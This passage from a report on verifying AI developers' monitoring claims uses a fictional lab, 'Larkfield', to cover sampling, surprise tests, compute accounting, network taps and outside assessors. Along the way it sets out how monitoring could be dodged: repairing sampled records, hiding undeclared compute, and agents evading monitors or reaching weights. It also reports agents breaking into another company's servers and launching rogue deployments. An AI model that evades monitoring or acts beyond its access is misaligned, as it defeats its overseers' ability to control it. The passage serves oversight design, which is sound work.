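where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In the earlier example, Larkfield's keyserver released the key to staff 60 times, and three of those releases broke the two-approval rule. An assessor who checked 20 of the 60 would have had a 71% chance of finding at least one of the three. The simpler formula gives 64%, because it ignores the fact that each sound item the assessor removes makes the next one more likely to be a failure. A 95% chance would have taken 38 releases.

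The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, uses an approximation that is easier to calculate:

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*<sup>1/*D*</sup>)

Here *β* is the acceptable chance of missing every failure. For the 60 releases, this also gives 38. Nuclear inspectors set *D* to the number of containers someone would have to falsify to divert a worrying amount of material. An assessor could likewise set *D* to the number of unmonitored agent sessions that would be enough to cause serious harm, but that number might be one.

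All these formulas hold only if the assessor recognizes every failure in the sample. The IAEA therefore distinguishes the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of identifying it as defective. If reruns revealed only half the failures, the assessor would need 5,990 sessions instead of 2,995.

### Rare failures

If only ten of the 10 million sessions went unmonitored, a random sample of 2,995 would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 2.6 million. As in the search for tampered servers, random sampling is much better at finding common failures than rare ones.

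A sample can also miss short interruptions. Larkfield runs about 230 sessions a minute, so if Heron 4 stopped for an hour, almost 14,000 sessions would go unmonitored. The sample of 2,995 would have a 98% chance of including at least one. If Heron 4 stopped for five minutes, the chance would fall to 29%, but an agent might do a lot of damage in that time.

The assessor can improve the odds by sampling more heavily where a failure would matter most. Say that 20,000 of the month's sessions had access to model weights or to the monitor's own code. If all ten unmonitored sessions were in this group, the assessor could divide the same 2,995 checks in different ways:

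| Checks in the high-risk group | Checks among all other sessions | Chance of finding one of the ten | Failure rate that a clean sample rules out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 (plain random sample) | About 2,989 | 0.3% | Above 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 995 | 65% | Above 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 80% | None |

The middle option is probably best, since it offers a good chance of finding the ten sessions and still gives some information about the rest. The assessor could also rerun Heron 4 on all 20,000 high-risk sessions and sample only the others.

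The groups must be based on something the assessor can verify, such as each session's permissions. If Larkfield's staff decided which sessions were high-risk, they could leave out the embarrassing ones. Even an honest classification can miss dangerous sessions, because an agent might find a way to reach the weights from a session that wasn't supposed to have access.

The percentages can understate the value of finding one failure, because the assessor can then look for the same cause in other records. For example, if a rerun exposes the bug that records a zero for skipped sessions, a program can search all 10 million records for suspicious zeros.

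### How auditors test a control

Accountants have used samples to test companies' controls for decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the US. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a control failing 5% of the time. If a sample of 60 items contains no failures, the auditor may accept the control. If it contains two or more, the risk that the true failure rate is above 5% may be too high. The 3/*p* rule gives the same sample size, since 3 ÷ 0.05 is 60.

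An assessor of AI developers would need a much stricter limit, because a 5% failure rate at Larkfield would mean 500,000 unmonitored sessions a month. Even if all 25 items in a typical SOC 2 sample are sound, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%. Samples this small may be adequate for access approvals, which number in the dozens or hundreds, but they provide little evidence about a monitor that should read millions of transcripts.

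The auditors' methods are easier to borrow than their sample sizes. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers tests of internal controls, ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. For Heron 4 they would be:

1. asking engineers whether it is running
2. watching it run
3. reading its records
4. rerunning it on past sessions and comparing the scores

The standard doesn't accept the first kind on its own, and it notes that testing over a longer period gives more evidence. A clean result from 2,995 sessions in the last week of March wouldn't show that Heron 4 had worked in January. If the assessor spread the same number of sessions over the whole quarter, the sample would very likely reveal a long interruption in any month.

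Under PCAOB rules, an auditor can consider a control effective even if it occasionally fails. But Larkfield claims that Heron 4 scores *every* session, so one failure makes the claim false. The assessor should report any failure but also estimate the failure rate, since one missed session in 10 million is very different from one in 100.

### Choosing the sample after the records are fixed

A developer that knows which sessions the assessor will check can make sure those are in order. Larkfield therefore shouldn't choose the sample or be able to predict it. If the assessor always took every 3,339th session, starting from the first, Larkfield could run Heron 4 on those sessions and skip the others.

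The timing matters too. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warns that somebody may tamper with the population before the inspector draws a sample from it. If the assessor announced the sample while Larkfield could still edit its records, Larkfield could repair the 2,995 chosen entries and leave the other failures alone. A tamper-evident log makes it possible to fix the records first:

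1. Before the month ends, Larkfield and the assessor each pick a long random number and publish a commitment to it.
2. Larkfield closes the month's log, and independent witnesses sign the final checkpoint.
3. Larkfield and the assessor reveal their numbers. They hash the two together to produce a value called the seed. Neither can control the seed, because each had to commit to a number before seeing the other's.
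4. For the first selection, they hash the seed followed by 1, divide the result by the number of sessions, and use the remainder as the session's position in the log. They do the same with 2, 3 and so on, skipping repeats, until they have 2,995 different sessions.
5. Larkfield produces those transcripts and their inclusion proofs by an agreed deadline.

Anyone with the seed can repeat the fourth step and confirm that the assessor didn't pick the sessions by hand. The proofs would total at most 2.3 MB, so the main work would be examining the transcripts. If outsiders suspected Larkfield and the assessor of working together, the two could add a number that neither controls, such as the result of a public lottery held after the log closes.

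Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests a similar order for agreements between states. A developer's hardware would produce commitments while it runs. Inspectors in a secure data center that both sides oversee would later use the commitments to check that the developer had supplied the original data.

Larkfield might also fail to produce a transcript. The PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily count an item they can't examine as a failure. Without this rule, Larkfield could hide a failure by losing the evidence. The assessor should also draw the sample before any agreed deletion date, while Larkfield still has the transcripts.

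### Live tests

A sample of past sessions may include few or no real emergencies. In a quiet month, Heron 4 might flag 1,000 sessions that all prove harmless, and the records would show little about how staff respond to a dangerous one. In a live test, the assessor creates harmless cases that should trigger an alert and follows each one through the system.

Suppose the assessor prepares 200 such cases. In one, an agent tries to open a decoy file labeled as model weights. In another, it tries to send random data to an address that the assessor controls. Each case contains a hidden mark so the assessor can find it later. The assessor first runs the cases through a protected copy of Heron 4 and keeps only those that score above the threshold, because a case that the copy misses would reveal a weakness in the monitor rather than a failure to run it. If Heron 4 then fails to flag one of the remaining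 cases, it probably isn't running as described.

The assessor starts the sessions at random times over three months, using the same tools as Larkfield's staff. Before the first one, the assessor publishes a commitment to the full list, so that nobody can later add or remove a test to improve the result. The results might look like this:

| Step | Tests that passed | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
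|---|---|---|---|
| The log contains the session | 198 of 200 | 99.0% | 96.4–99.7% |
| Heron 4 flags it | 194 of 198 | 98.0% | 94.9–99.2% |
| A reviewer opens it within 24 hours | 182 of 194 | 93.8% | 89.5–96.4% |
| The reviewer reports it as serious | 164 of 182 | 90.1% | 84.9–93.7% |

Each step had a pass rate of at least 90%, but only 164 of the original 200 cases (82%) passed all four. The failures had different causes. The two sessions missing from the log both came from a new tool, and the four that Heron 4 didn't flag came from a team still using Heron 3. Reviewers opened 12 cases late. They closed another 18 as harmless, most of them within a minute, which suggests they were skimming.

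A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The intervals in the table use the Wilson formula. If *x* of *n* tests succeed, *q* is *x*/*n*, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Wilson interval as one of two good choices for small samples and shows that the standard textbook interval is unreliable. For example, if reviewers read 40 of 40 test cases on time, the textbook formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, even though 40 tests can't rule out occasional failures. The Wilson formula gives 91% to 100%.

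The interval implies that Larkfield misses its 24-hour promise for between 3.6% and 10.5% of alerts. This assumes that the tests are independent and that staff treat them like real alerts. If all 12 late cases came from one holiday weekend, the 194 tests would amount to far fewer independent ones, and the correct interval would be wider.

Live tests take up reviewers' time. Heron 4 normally flags about 3,000 sessions in three months, so 194 more would add about 6% to the workload. The assessor also has to make sure a test doesn't lead to a real shutdown or a call to the police. The assessor could keep a phone line open at all hours so that Larkfield can call, once a reviewer has recorded a decision, to ask whether the case was a test.

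### Why advance warning spoils a test

If Larkfield's managers know the tests will run in the first week of June, they can put extra reviewers on duty that week. The assessor will then measure how quickly Larkfield reads alerts when it expects an inspection. Staff who learn what the test cases look like can prioritize those cases all year without improving anything else.

Repeating the same cases eventually has this effect even if nobody leaks them. Reviewers will recognize the decoy file the third time they see it, and Heron 4 may get better at spotting it if Larkfield trains the monitor on past alerts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and to protect the criteria from gaming. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them.

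Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they visit a site. According to the IAEA, its standard agreements usually require at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week elsewhere, but inspectors can make some visits without notice. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021), in *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*, write that the agency schedules its random inspections by both date and time and gives the site only short notice.

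At plants that make nuclear fuel, the agency combines short-notice inspections with something like a commitment. The operator regularly sends details of its operations to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time. Inspectors arrive on a random date and compare the plant with what the operator has already declared. The operator can't adjust the declaration to suit the visit because it sent the declaration before it knew about the visit.

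The same approach would suit claims about Larkfield that can be checked on site. Larkfield could log how many reviewers are on duty and which servers run Heron 4, and the assessor could arrive at a random hour to compare the log with what is there. A week's notice would give Larkfield time to borrow reviewers from another office. Nuclear inspectors call this trick "borrowing". In their case, two plants move the same material back and forth so that it is counted twice, and inspectors sometimes visit several sites at once to prevent this.

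Developers are likely to object that surprise visits would expose trade secrets. The IAEA has addressed a similar concern at some uranium enrichment plants, where inspectors can enter the most sensitive area at short notice, but under rules that limit what they do there and protect the technology.

### How inspections and penalties deter cheating

Inspections can also discourage cheating. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule. The subject grew out of arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its later uses in areas such as auditing and environmental protection.

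Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out a basic version. The party under inspection gains *d* if it cheats without being caught and loses *b* if it is caught. If it obeys the rule, it gains and loses nothing. Cheating doesn't pay when

chance of detection > *d* ÷ (*b* + *d*)

Suppose Larkfield could save $2 million by secretly skipping 1% of Heron 4's work. The detection rate needed to deter it, and so the number of sessions the assessor has to sample, depends heavily on the penalty:

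| Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed | Sessions to sample |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 67% | 110 |
| $8 million | Above 20% | 23 |
| $98 million | Above 2% | 3 |

A large penalty can therefore make up for a small sample, but only to a point. If Larkfield could get the same $2 million by skipping ten important sessions, the $8 million penalty would deter it only if the assessor sampled about 220,000 sessions. Penalties don't prevent accidents, and a fine on Larkfield wouldn't deter an AI agent that interfered with its own monitoring.

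False accusations also weaken the deterrent, because a developer gains less from obeying the rule if the assessor sometimes penalizes honest developers. The chance of catching a cheat then has to be higher to compensate. This is a practical concern when the assessor reruns a test, since rounding can make the new score differ slightly from the one an honest developer reported.

Avenhaus applies a similar model to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Passengers have no reason to dodge the fare if the chance of a check is at least the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would need to check one passenger in 20. Munich's real figures roughly met this condition, but the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the inspectors' cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and avoided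 them.

Timing matters when the inspector can make only a few visits, the problem Dresher studied. Suppose an assessor can visit Larkfield once a year, in either the first half or the second. Larkfield can cheat in one half, gaining 1 if it gets away with it and losing 1 if caught. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the assessor should visit in the first half with probability 1/3. The probability is below 1/2 because an early visit leaves Larkfield free to cheat for the rest of the year, while the possibility of a later visit still deters it.

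Larkfield's expected gain from cheating is then 1/3 in either half. If it cheats in the first half, it succeeds two times in three and is caught one time in three, for an average of 2/3 − 1/3. If it waits, it can cheat safely only if the assessor has already visited, which happens one time in three.

Assessors should avoid using up their last visit. They could decide at random each day whether to come, regardless of earlier visits, so that an inspection on Monday wouldn't rule out another on Tuesday. Von Stengel also finds that an inspector does better by openly committing to a random schedule, because the other side then obeys as long as inspections remain. The assessor should therefore tell Larkfield how often to expect visits, but not on which days.

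### What the sample leaves out

A sample gives information only about the population it came from. If the assessor draws 2,995 sessions from Larkfield's log for March, the result doesn't cover April or anything that Larkfield's logging software failed to record. If 100,000 sessions bypassed the log, none of them could appear in the sample, even if the assessor checked 10 times as many logged sessions.

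Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish between verifying that a state's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and verifying that there are no large undeclared uses. Random sampling is a tool for the first task.

Live tests can reveal slightly more. The assessor had started the test sessions, and so could tell that two were missing from Larkfield's log. But this method covers only the tools the assessor thinks to try.

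Auditors who suspect that a company has left items out of its accounts look for them in other records. For unrecorded sales, the PCAOB suggests checking whether each shipment in the shipping documents appears in the accounts as a sale. An assessor looking for unrecorded agent sessions likewise needs a source that the logging software doesn't produce.

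## Finding activity that the records leave out

Logs, attestations and samples cover only the systems a developer has connected to them. If a team at Larkfield ran a model on other servers, the model would still use chips, draw power and move data across a network. Somebody would pay for it, and some staff would probably know. The assessor can look for these traces and check whether Larkfield's declared work accounts for them.

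Baker and colleagues separate the search for undeclared work on machines the assessor knows about from the search for machines the developer never mentioned.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting deals with known machines. It compares the time the chips spent working with the time that the declared work should have taken:

1. List every AI chip, using purchase records, serial numbers and inspections.
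2. Measure how many hours the chips were busy, for example with an electricity meter on each server.
3. Add up the calculations in the declared work, and rerun a sample of it to check the total.
4. Estimate how many chip-hours those calculations needed, and subtract this from the hours measured.

The fourth step is the difficult one. Baker and colleagues give this formula for it:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

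An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so utilization varies. Baker and colleagues report figures from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software.

Suppose Larkfield has 20,000 chips and keeps them all busy for a 30-day month, for a total of 14.4 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform up to 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. Larkfield declares 2.07 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for all its training, experiments and agent sessions. If the chips did nothing else, their utilization was 40%.

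That is a believable figure, but the totals fit another story equally well. The declared work might have run at 50% utilization and finished in 11.5 million chip-hours, leaving 2.9 million for something that Larkfield didn't declare. The largest share of chip time that Larkfield could hide is

1 − (apparent utilization ÷ best plausible utilization)

The table shows how quickly this grows if an agent session takes about nine minutes of one chip's time. At that rate, the 10 million declared sessions use a tenth of the total.

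| Best plausible utilization | Chip-hours Larkfield could hide | Equivalent in chips running all month | Equivalent in agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 350,000 (2.4%) | 490 | 2.4 million |
| 45% | 1.6 million (11%) | 2,200 | 11 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million (20%) | 4,000 | 20 million |
| 60% | 4.8 million (33%) | 6,700 | 33 million |

If the assessor can't rule out 50% utilization, Larkfield could hide a full-scale training run. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per active weight per token, so 2.9 million chip-hours would be enough to train a model with 17 billion active weights, as many as Llama 4 Maverick, on about 50 trillion tokens. The 100,000 sessions that bypassed Larkfield's log would take up only 0.1% of the chip-hours. To notice them, the assessor would have to know the best plausible utilization to within 0.04 percentage points.

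The assessor also has to decide which way to err. If the assessor assumes 50%, an honest Larkfield running at 40% would appear to be hiding a fifth of its computing, but if the assessor assumes 40%, a Larkfield running at 50% could hide that much undetected. Baker and colleagues suggest choosing a high but achievable figure and helping honest developers reach it, perhaps with compensation. They note that training runs commonly achieve around 50%.

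More detailed measurements could narrow the range. Each job has a pattern of power use over time, so the assessor could run the declared jobs on similar chips and compare their patterns with the measured ones. But nobody knows how easily a developer could run a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its expected pattern. Baker and colleagues conclude that measuring chips from the outside is best suited to cases where a small share of undeclared activity doesn't matter much.

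### Recording the traffic

Network recording can show what a model was doing, because its instructions and replies have to travel to and from the machines that run it. Cankaya makes this the core of the verification system for rival states. At Larkfield it would work like this:

1. **Close off the machines.** Larkfield groups its AI servers so that data can enter and leave each group only over monitored links. For models that answer requests, a group might contain a few hundred chips.
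2. **Copy the traffic.** A splitter in each fiber-optic cable sends a copy of the light to a simple recording device, called a network tap. The tap hashes the data without interpreting it and sends only the hashes to the assessor.
3. **Keep the originals.** Larkfield stores the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which session. It also recomputes the hashes, to confirm that the tap is sending the assessor nothing else.
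4. **Choose a sample.** The assessor later picks some of the hashes at random. Larkfield takes the matching traffic into a secure room on its own premises, where the computers have no uncontrolled connection to the outside.
5. **Repeat the work.** Those computers check the traffic against the hashes, reconstruct the request and run the model again.
6. **Release the verdict.** The assessor learns whether the sample passed but doesn't see its contents.

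If Larkfield can't produce traffic that matches a chosen hash, it fails the check outright. If the model gives a different reply the second time, the two sides investigate.

The taps record traffic whether or not Larkfield's software logs it, so a random sample can now find unlogged sessions. Suppose the 100,000 missing sessions produced 1% of the recorded traffic. A random sample of 299 stretches of traffic would have a 95% chance of including part of at least one missing session. If it did, Larkfield would have to explain traffic that didn't belong to any session in its log.

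Recording would also help detect altered transcripts. If an agent ran 40 commands on other machines, all 40 would have crossed the link. Larkfield couldn't present a version with 39 as complete, because it wouldn't match the hashes.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, describes a similar arrangement, except that the developer's country and the country checking it would jointly build and guard a neutral data center. The repeated calculations would run there, and neither side could read the data. The hashes could come from network devices, secure enclaves or both. If both were used, a cheat would have to defeat two separate systems. Cankaya prefers to keep the secure room inside the developer's building so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form.

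Both versions can miss activity. Taps record only traffic on the links they are attached to, and most of the work in a training run can happen within one group of machines. Unless the group also had taps inside it, only the training data going in and the finished weights coming out would have to pass a tap. Baker and colleagues add that recorded traffic is useful only if the developer leaves it unencrypted or shares the key. Cankaya expects that defenses could limit secret signals through other physical channels to less than a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them.

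### What exists and what it would cost

Power meters, cameras, and network taps at the edge of a data center can be added to existing machines, so unlike FlexHEG, this approach doesn't require new AI hardware. Recording all the traffic between individual chips is much harder. Baker and colleagues expect that it would require redesigning equipment that manufacturers often build into the same package as the chip.

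Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that the upfront cost of taps at the edge is less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center. If Larkfield paid $30,000 for each of its 20,000 chips, the chips alone cost $600 million, and 0.01% of that is $60,000. The estimate assumes that total traffic at the edge is at most about 100 times the traffic from requests and replies, and Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic as an open question. Cankaya's target for the whole system, of which the taps are only one part, is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%, which is $6 million for Larkfield's chips. Cankaya also wants deployment to take weeks or months. These are design goals, and nobody has yet shown that a real system could meet them.

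Harack and colleagues think devices separate from the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. They expect verification of data center computing as a whole to take a few years of serious effort, and do not specify the cost of the network version.

Many of the parts needed to find unrecorded activity already exist. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, though Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version hardwired into a simpler chip, which nobody has made. Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a small language model, Qwen3 4B. Amodo, an engineering company, has run early experiments on proving that a machine's memory holds nothing unexpected. Amodo's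 *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says the company is building verification tools but needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most.

As of late 2026, no one appears to have combined the parts into a complete system or had a skilled team try to cheat one.

### Meters, bills and cloud providers

An assessor can also use figures that other organizations already collect for their own reasons. For example, the electricity company measures Larkfield's power use, and anyone who rents chips to Larkfield keeps track of the bill.

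Power readings work best for finding entire sites. According to Harack and colleagues, even rough information about electricity use could reveal a data center missing from a developer's list. But they also report that even detailed readings from inside a data center can't reliably identify the work being done there. The readings are also too noisy to reveal small amounts of activity. Larkfield's 100,000 unlogged sessions would add about 0.1% to its chips' electricity use, while Baker and colleagues cite a Meta training run whose speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because temperature affected the chips. Inspectors would also have to look for unmetered cables and backup generators.

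Bills are more precise, because cloud companies usually charge by the chip-hour. Suppose Larkfield declares 2 million rented chip-hours, but its invoices add up to 2.3 million. The assessor can see that 300,000 are missing from the declaration without knowing anything about utilization. They might belong to an account that one team opened for an experiment and never connected to the log. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger methods because a company can forge documents, though it would need accomplices who might talk.

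A cloud provider's records can show more than the bill does, including which account started each machine, when the machine stopped and how much data it sent. The assessor should get these records directly from the provider, because Larkfield could leave an account out of its own copy. The records don't show which model ran or whether Heron 4 read that model's output, and they aren't an independent count if the developer owns the cloud.

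For chips that Larkfield owns, the nearest equivalent is the manufacturer's sales records. If the manufacturer delivered 21,000 chips and the assessor's list has 20,000, Larkfield has to account for the other 1,000. For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues also suggest that inspectors trace random samples of chips from the factory to their eventual destruction, and look for hidden data centers using satellite images and equipment suppliers' records.

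None of these records can prove that the list is complete. Harack and colleagues describe this as the central difficulty in checking an organization's computer systems. A developer can let inspectors examine every system it has declared without showing that it has no others.

### Asking the staff

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If 100 people know about a hidden training run and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. With five people, the chance is 14%. These figures are only a rough guide because real colleagues influence one another, but a developer would still have reason to keep a deliberate violation to a small group.

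Automation makes it more practical for small groups to do the work. Baker and colleagues warn that staff will become a weaker source of evidence as AI does more of the work.

Interviews can also uncover gaps that nobody is hiding. The engineer who built Larkfield's new tool knows that it starts agent sessions but may not know that the log misses them. The assessor would find the gap by asking engineers to list every tool that can start an agent and comparing their answers with the list of tools connected to the log. For this reason Baker and colleagues want employees to be able to see the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work.

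To protect people who report something, Baker and colleagues also suggest that relevant staff could all make regular visits of equal length to an office the assessor controls, so that a visit wouldn't single anyone out. Rewards could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported awarding about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023, under a program that pays 10–30% of the resulting fines. To discourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues would pay only for reports that someone else can confirm.

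The same percentages would produce a modest reward in AI, at most $300,000 per violation under California's $1 million maximum penalty. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

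Legal protection for whistleblowers in the United States is patchy. California's SB 53 protects some of them, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards. An assessor therefore can't assure every Larkfield engineer that the law covers them.

Federal protection specific to AI was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand it. They point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. Reporting a false safety claim is a clearer case for protection than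 reporting a general fear about AI, because the claim itself may break California's law.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear the rules can be for staff who deal with outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety team members for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organization (relayed in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

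ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no further details.

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material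 before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also fear that the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from speaking openly.

OpenAI didn't say in its public statement what the researchers shared or which policies they broke, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even one to an organization it has invited in. But if staff don't know what they may tell an assessor, the careful ones will say very little. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree in advance on what staff may share. For example, employees might be free to describe a suspected violation and say where to look for evidence, but allowed to hand over models, data or code only through a system that keeps them confidential.

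### From a training run to a few sessions

How much the assessor can find depends mainly on the size of the hidden activity:

| Method | A large training run | 100,000 unlogged agent sessions | A few unlogged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Yes, if it exceeds the margin of error | No | No |
| Power readings | Probably, if it has its own site | No | No |
| Bills and cloud records | Yes, if it uses rented chips | Yes, if they used an undeclared account | Possibly, but easy to overlook |
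| Network recording | Probably, from the data going in and the weights coming out | Very likely, if they crossed a monitored link | Unlikely with a random sample |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Probably, since many people would know | Possibly, if the assessor asks about every tool | Only if someone noticed |

For Larkfield, the assessor should probably start with the invoices and interviews. They need no new technology, and they can reveal forgotten accounts and tools, which are the most likely gaps at an honest company. After that, network recording would add the most.

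A small undeclared system is the hardest to find. Suppose an engineer copied the weights to a test cluster in February and ran the model on eight chips for a month. That would use 0.04% of Larkfield's chip-hours, far too little to show up in compute accounting. The company already owns the chips, so there would be no separate bill, and a test cluster might well have no tap. The assessor would probably learn of it only if the engineer or a colleague mentioned it.

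## Outside assessors working inside companies

An assessor with a desk at Larkfield is more likely to hear about that test cluster than one who receives only logs and proofs, because employees mention such things in meetings and internal messages. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were letting outsiders work in roughly this way. How much these assessors can tell the public depends on what the company lets them see and what it can remove from their reports.

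### What a person can check that a proof cannot

Larkfield promises that staff read every flagged session within 24 hours, but neither an enclave nor a log can show how carefully they read. Live tests measure how reviewers handle planted cases. An assessor inside the company can also reread real flagged sessions.

Suppose the assessor draws a random sample of 300 alerts that reviewers closed as harmless over three months. The assessor reads each transcript and records a verdict before looking at the reviewer's decision. They disagree in 12 cases. The assessor asks the reviewers about these and learns that seven were authorized security tests that the transcripts didn't mention, and five were reviewer mistakes. The mistakes make up 1.7% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 3.8%. The assessor could tell the tests from the mistakes only by talking to people, because all 12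 looked the same in the transcripts.

A company's official list of exceptions can also be incomplete, even when nobody meant to hide anything. Suppose Larkfield's list shows 12 occasions in a quarter when someone exempted a team from a safety rule, but an assessor who can search the company's internal messages finds 15. In the three unlisted cases, an engineer had asked a manager in a chat, and the manager had changed a setting by hand during an outage.

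Release rules leave more room for interpretation. Larkfield can use its log to prove that it fixed a limit of 40 hacking tasks, that a new model solved 44, and that the result came before the model's first internal session. If managers then call the model's first month of use "extended testing", which the rule doesn't cover, every hash and signature will still be valid. But an assessor who reads the minutes or attends the meeting can find out who suggested the phrase, whether anyone objected, and whether managers had used it before.

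This kind of checking is slow. At 20 minutes each, 300 alerts take 100 hours, and all 3,000 from the quarter would take 1,000. It also has weaknesses that a proof doesn't. Reviewers may read more carefully while an assessor is in the building. An employee account opens only the systems Larkfield has connected to it. If the assessor uses a company laptop, Larkfield can see which files they open and guess what they will check next. The assessor should therefore keep private notes and draw samples only after Larkfield has closed the log.

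Outsiders also can't repeat the assessor's work. Anyone can check an inclusion proof, but the public has to trust the assessor's judgment that five alerts were mistakes and seven weren't.

### From testing models to examining companies

Outside groups have tested AI models before release for several years. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, with outside teams applying their own methods to early versions of its models, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, they examined areas such as deception, laboratory planning and hacking. These tests can show what a model can do, but they reveal little about whether the company monitors it afterward.

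METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has examined the companies themselves more closely than most outside assessors have. When it reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in October 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a larger pilot it ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written-out reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with it on what could become public, and then wrote a joint report on all four. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human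 knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made one that was hard to stop.

The companies had no right to approve the joint report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. They could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also leave the pilot silently at any time before approving the use of their information, so someone reading about four companies can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew.

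METR acknowledged that the pilot wasn't designed to provide "robust accountability". Because METR depends on good relations with companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A commenter below the report's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

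METR has also tested monitoring systems directly. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March, and another at OpenAI, conducted with the AI safety organization Redwood Research and published in October. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses. They provide evidence of how well the monitors resist attack, but not of whether the monitors were on every day.

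METR also reviews individual sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and in October 2026 it published a review of the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The value of such a review depends on how much the reviewer can see. Someone who has only the document can find weak arguments but can't check its factual claims. If Larkfield reported that Heron 4 scored every session, a reader could ask how Larkfield had counted the sessions but couldn't check the count.

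### Who can see, publish and redact

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators are meant to see this material and report their conclusions and evidence.

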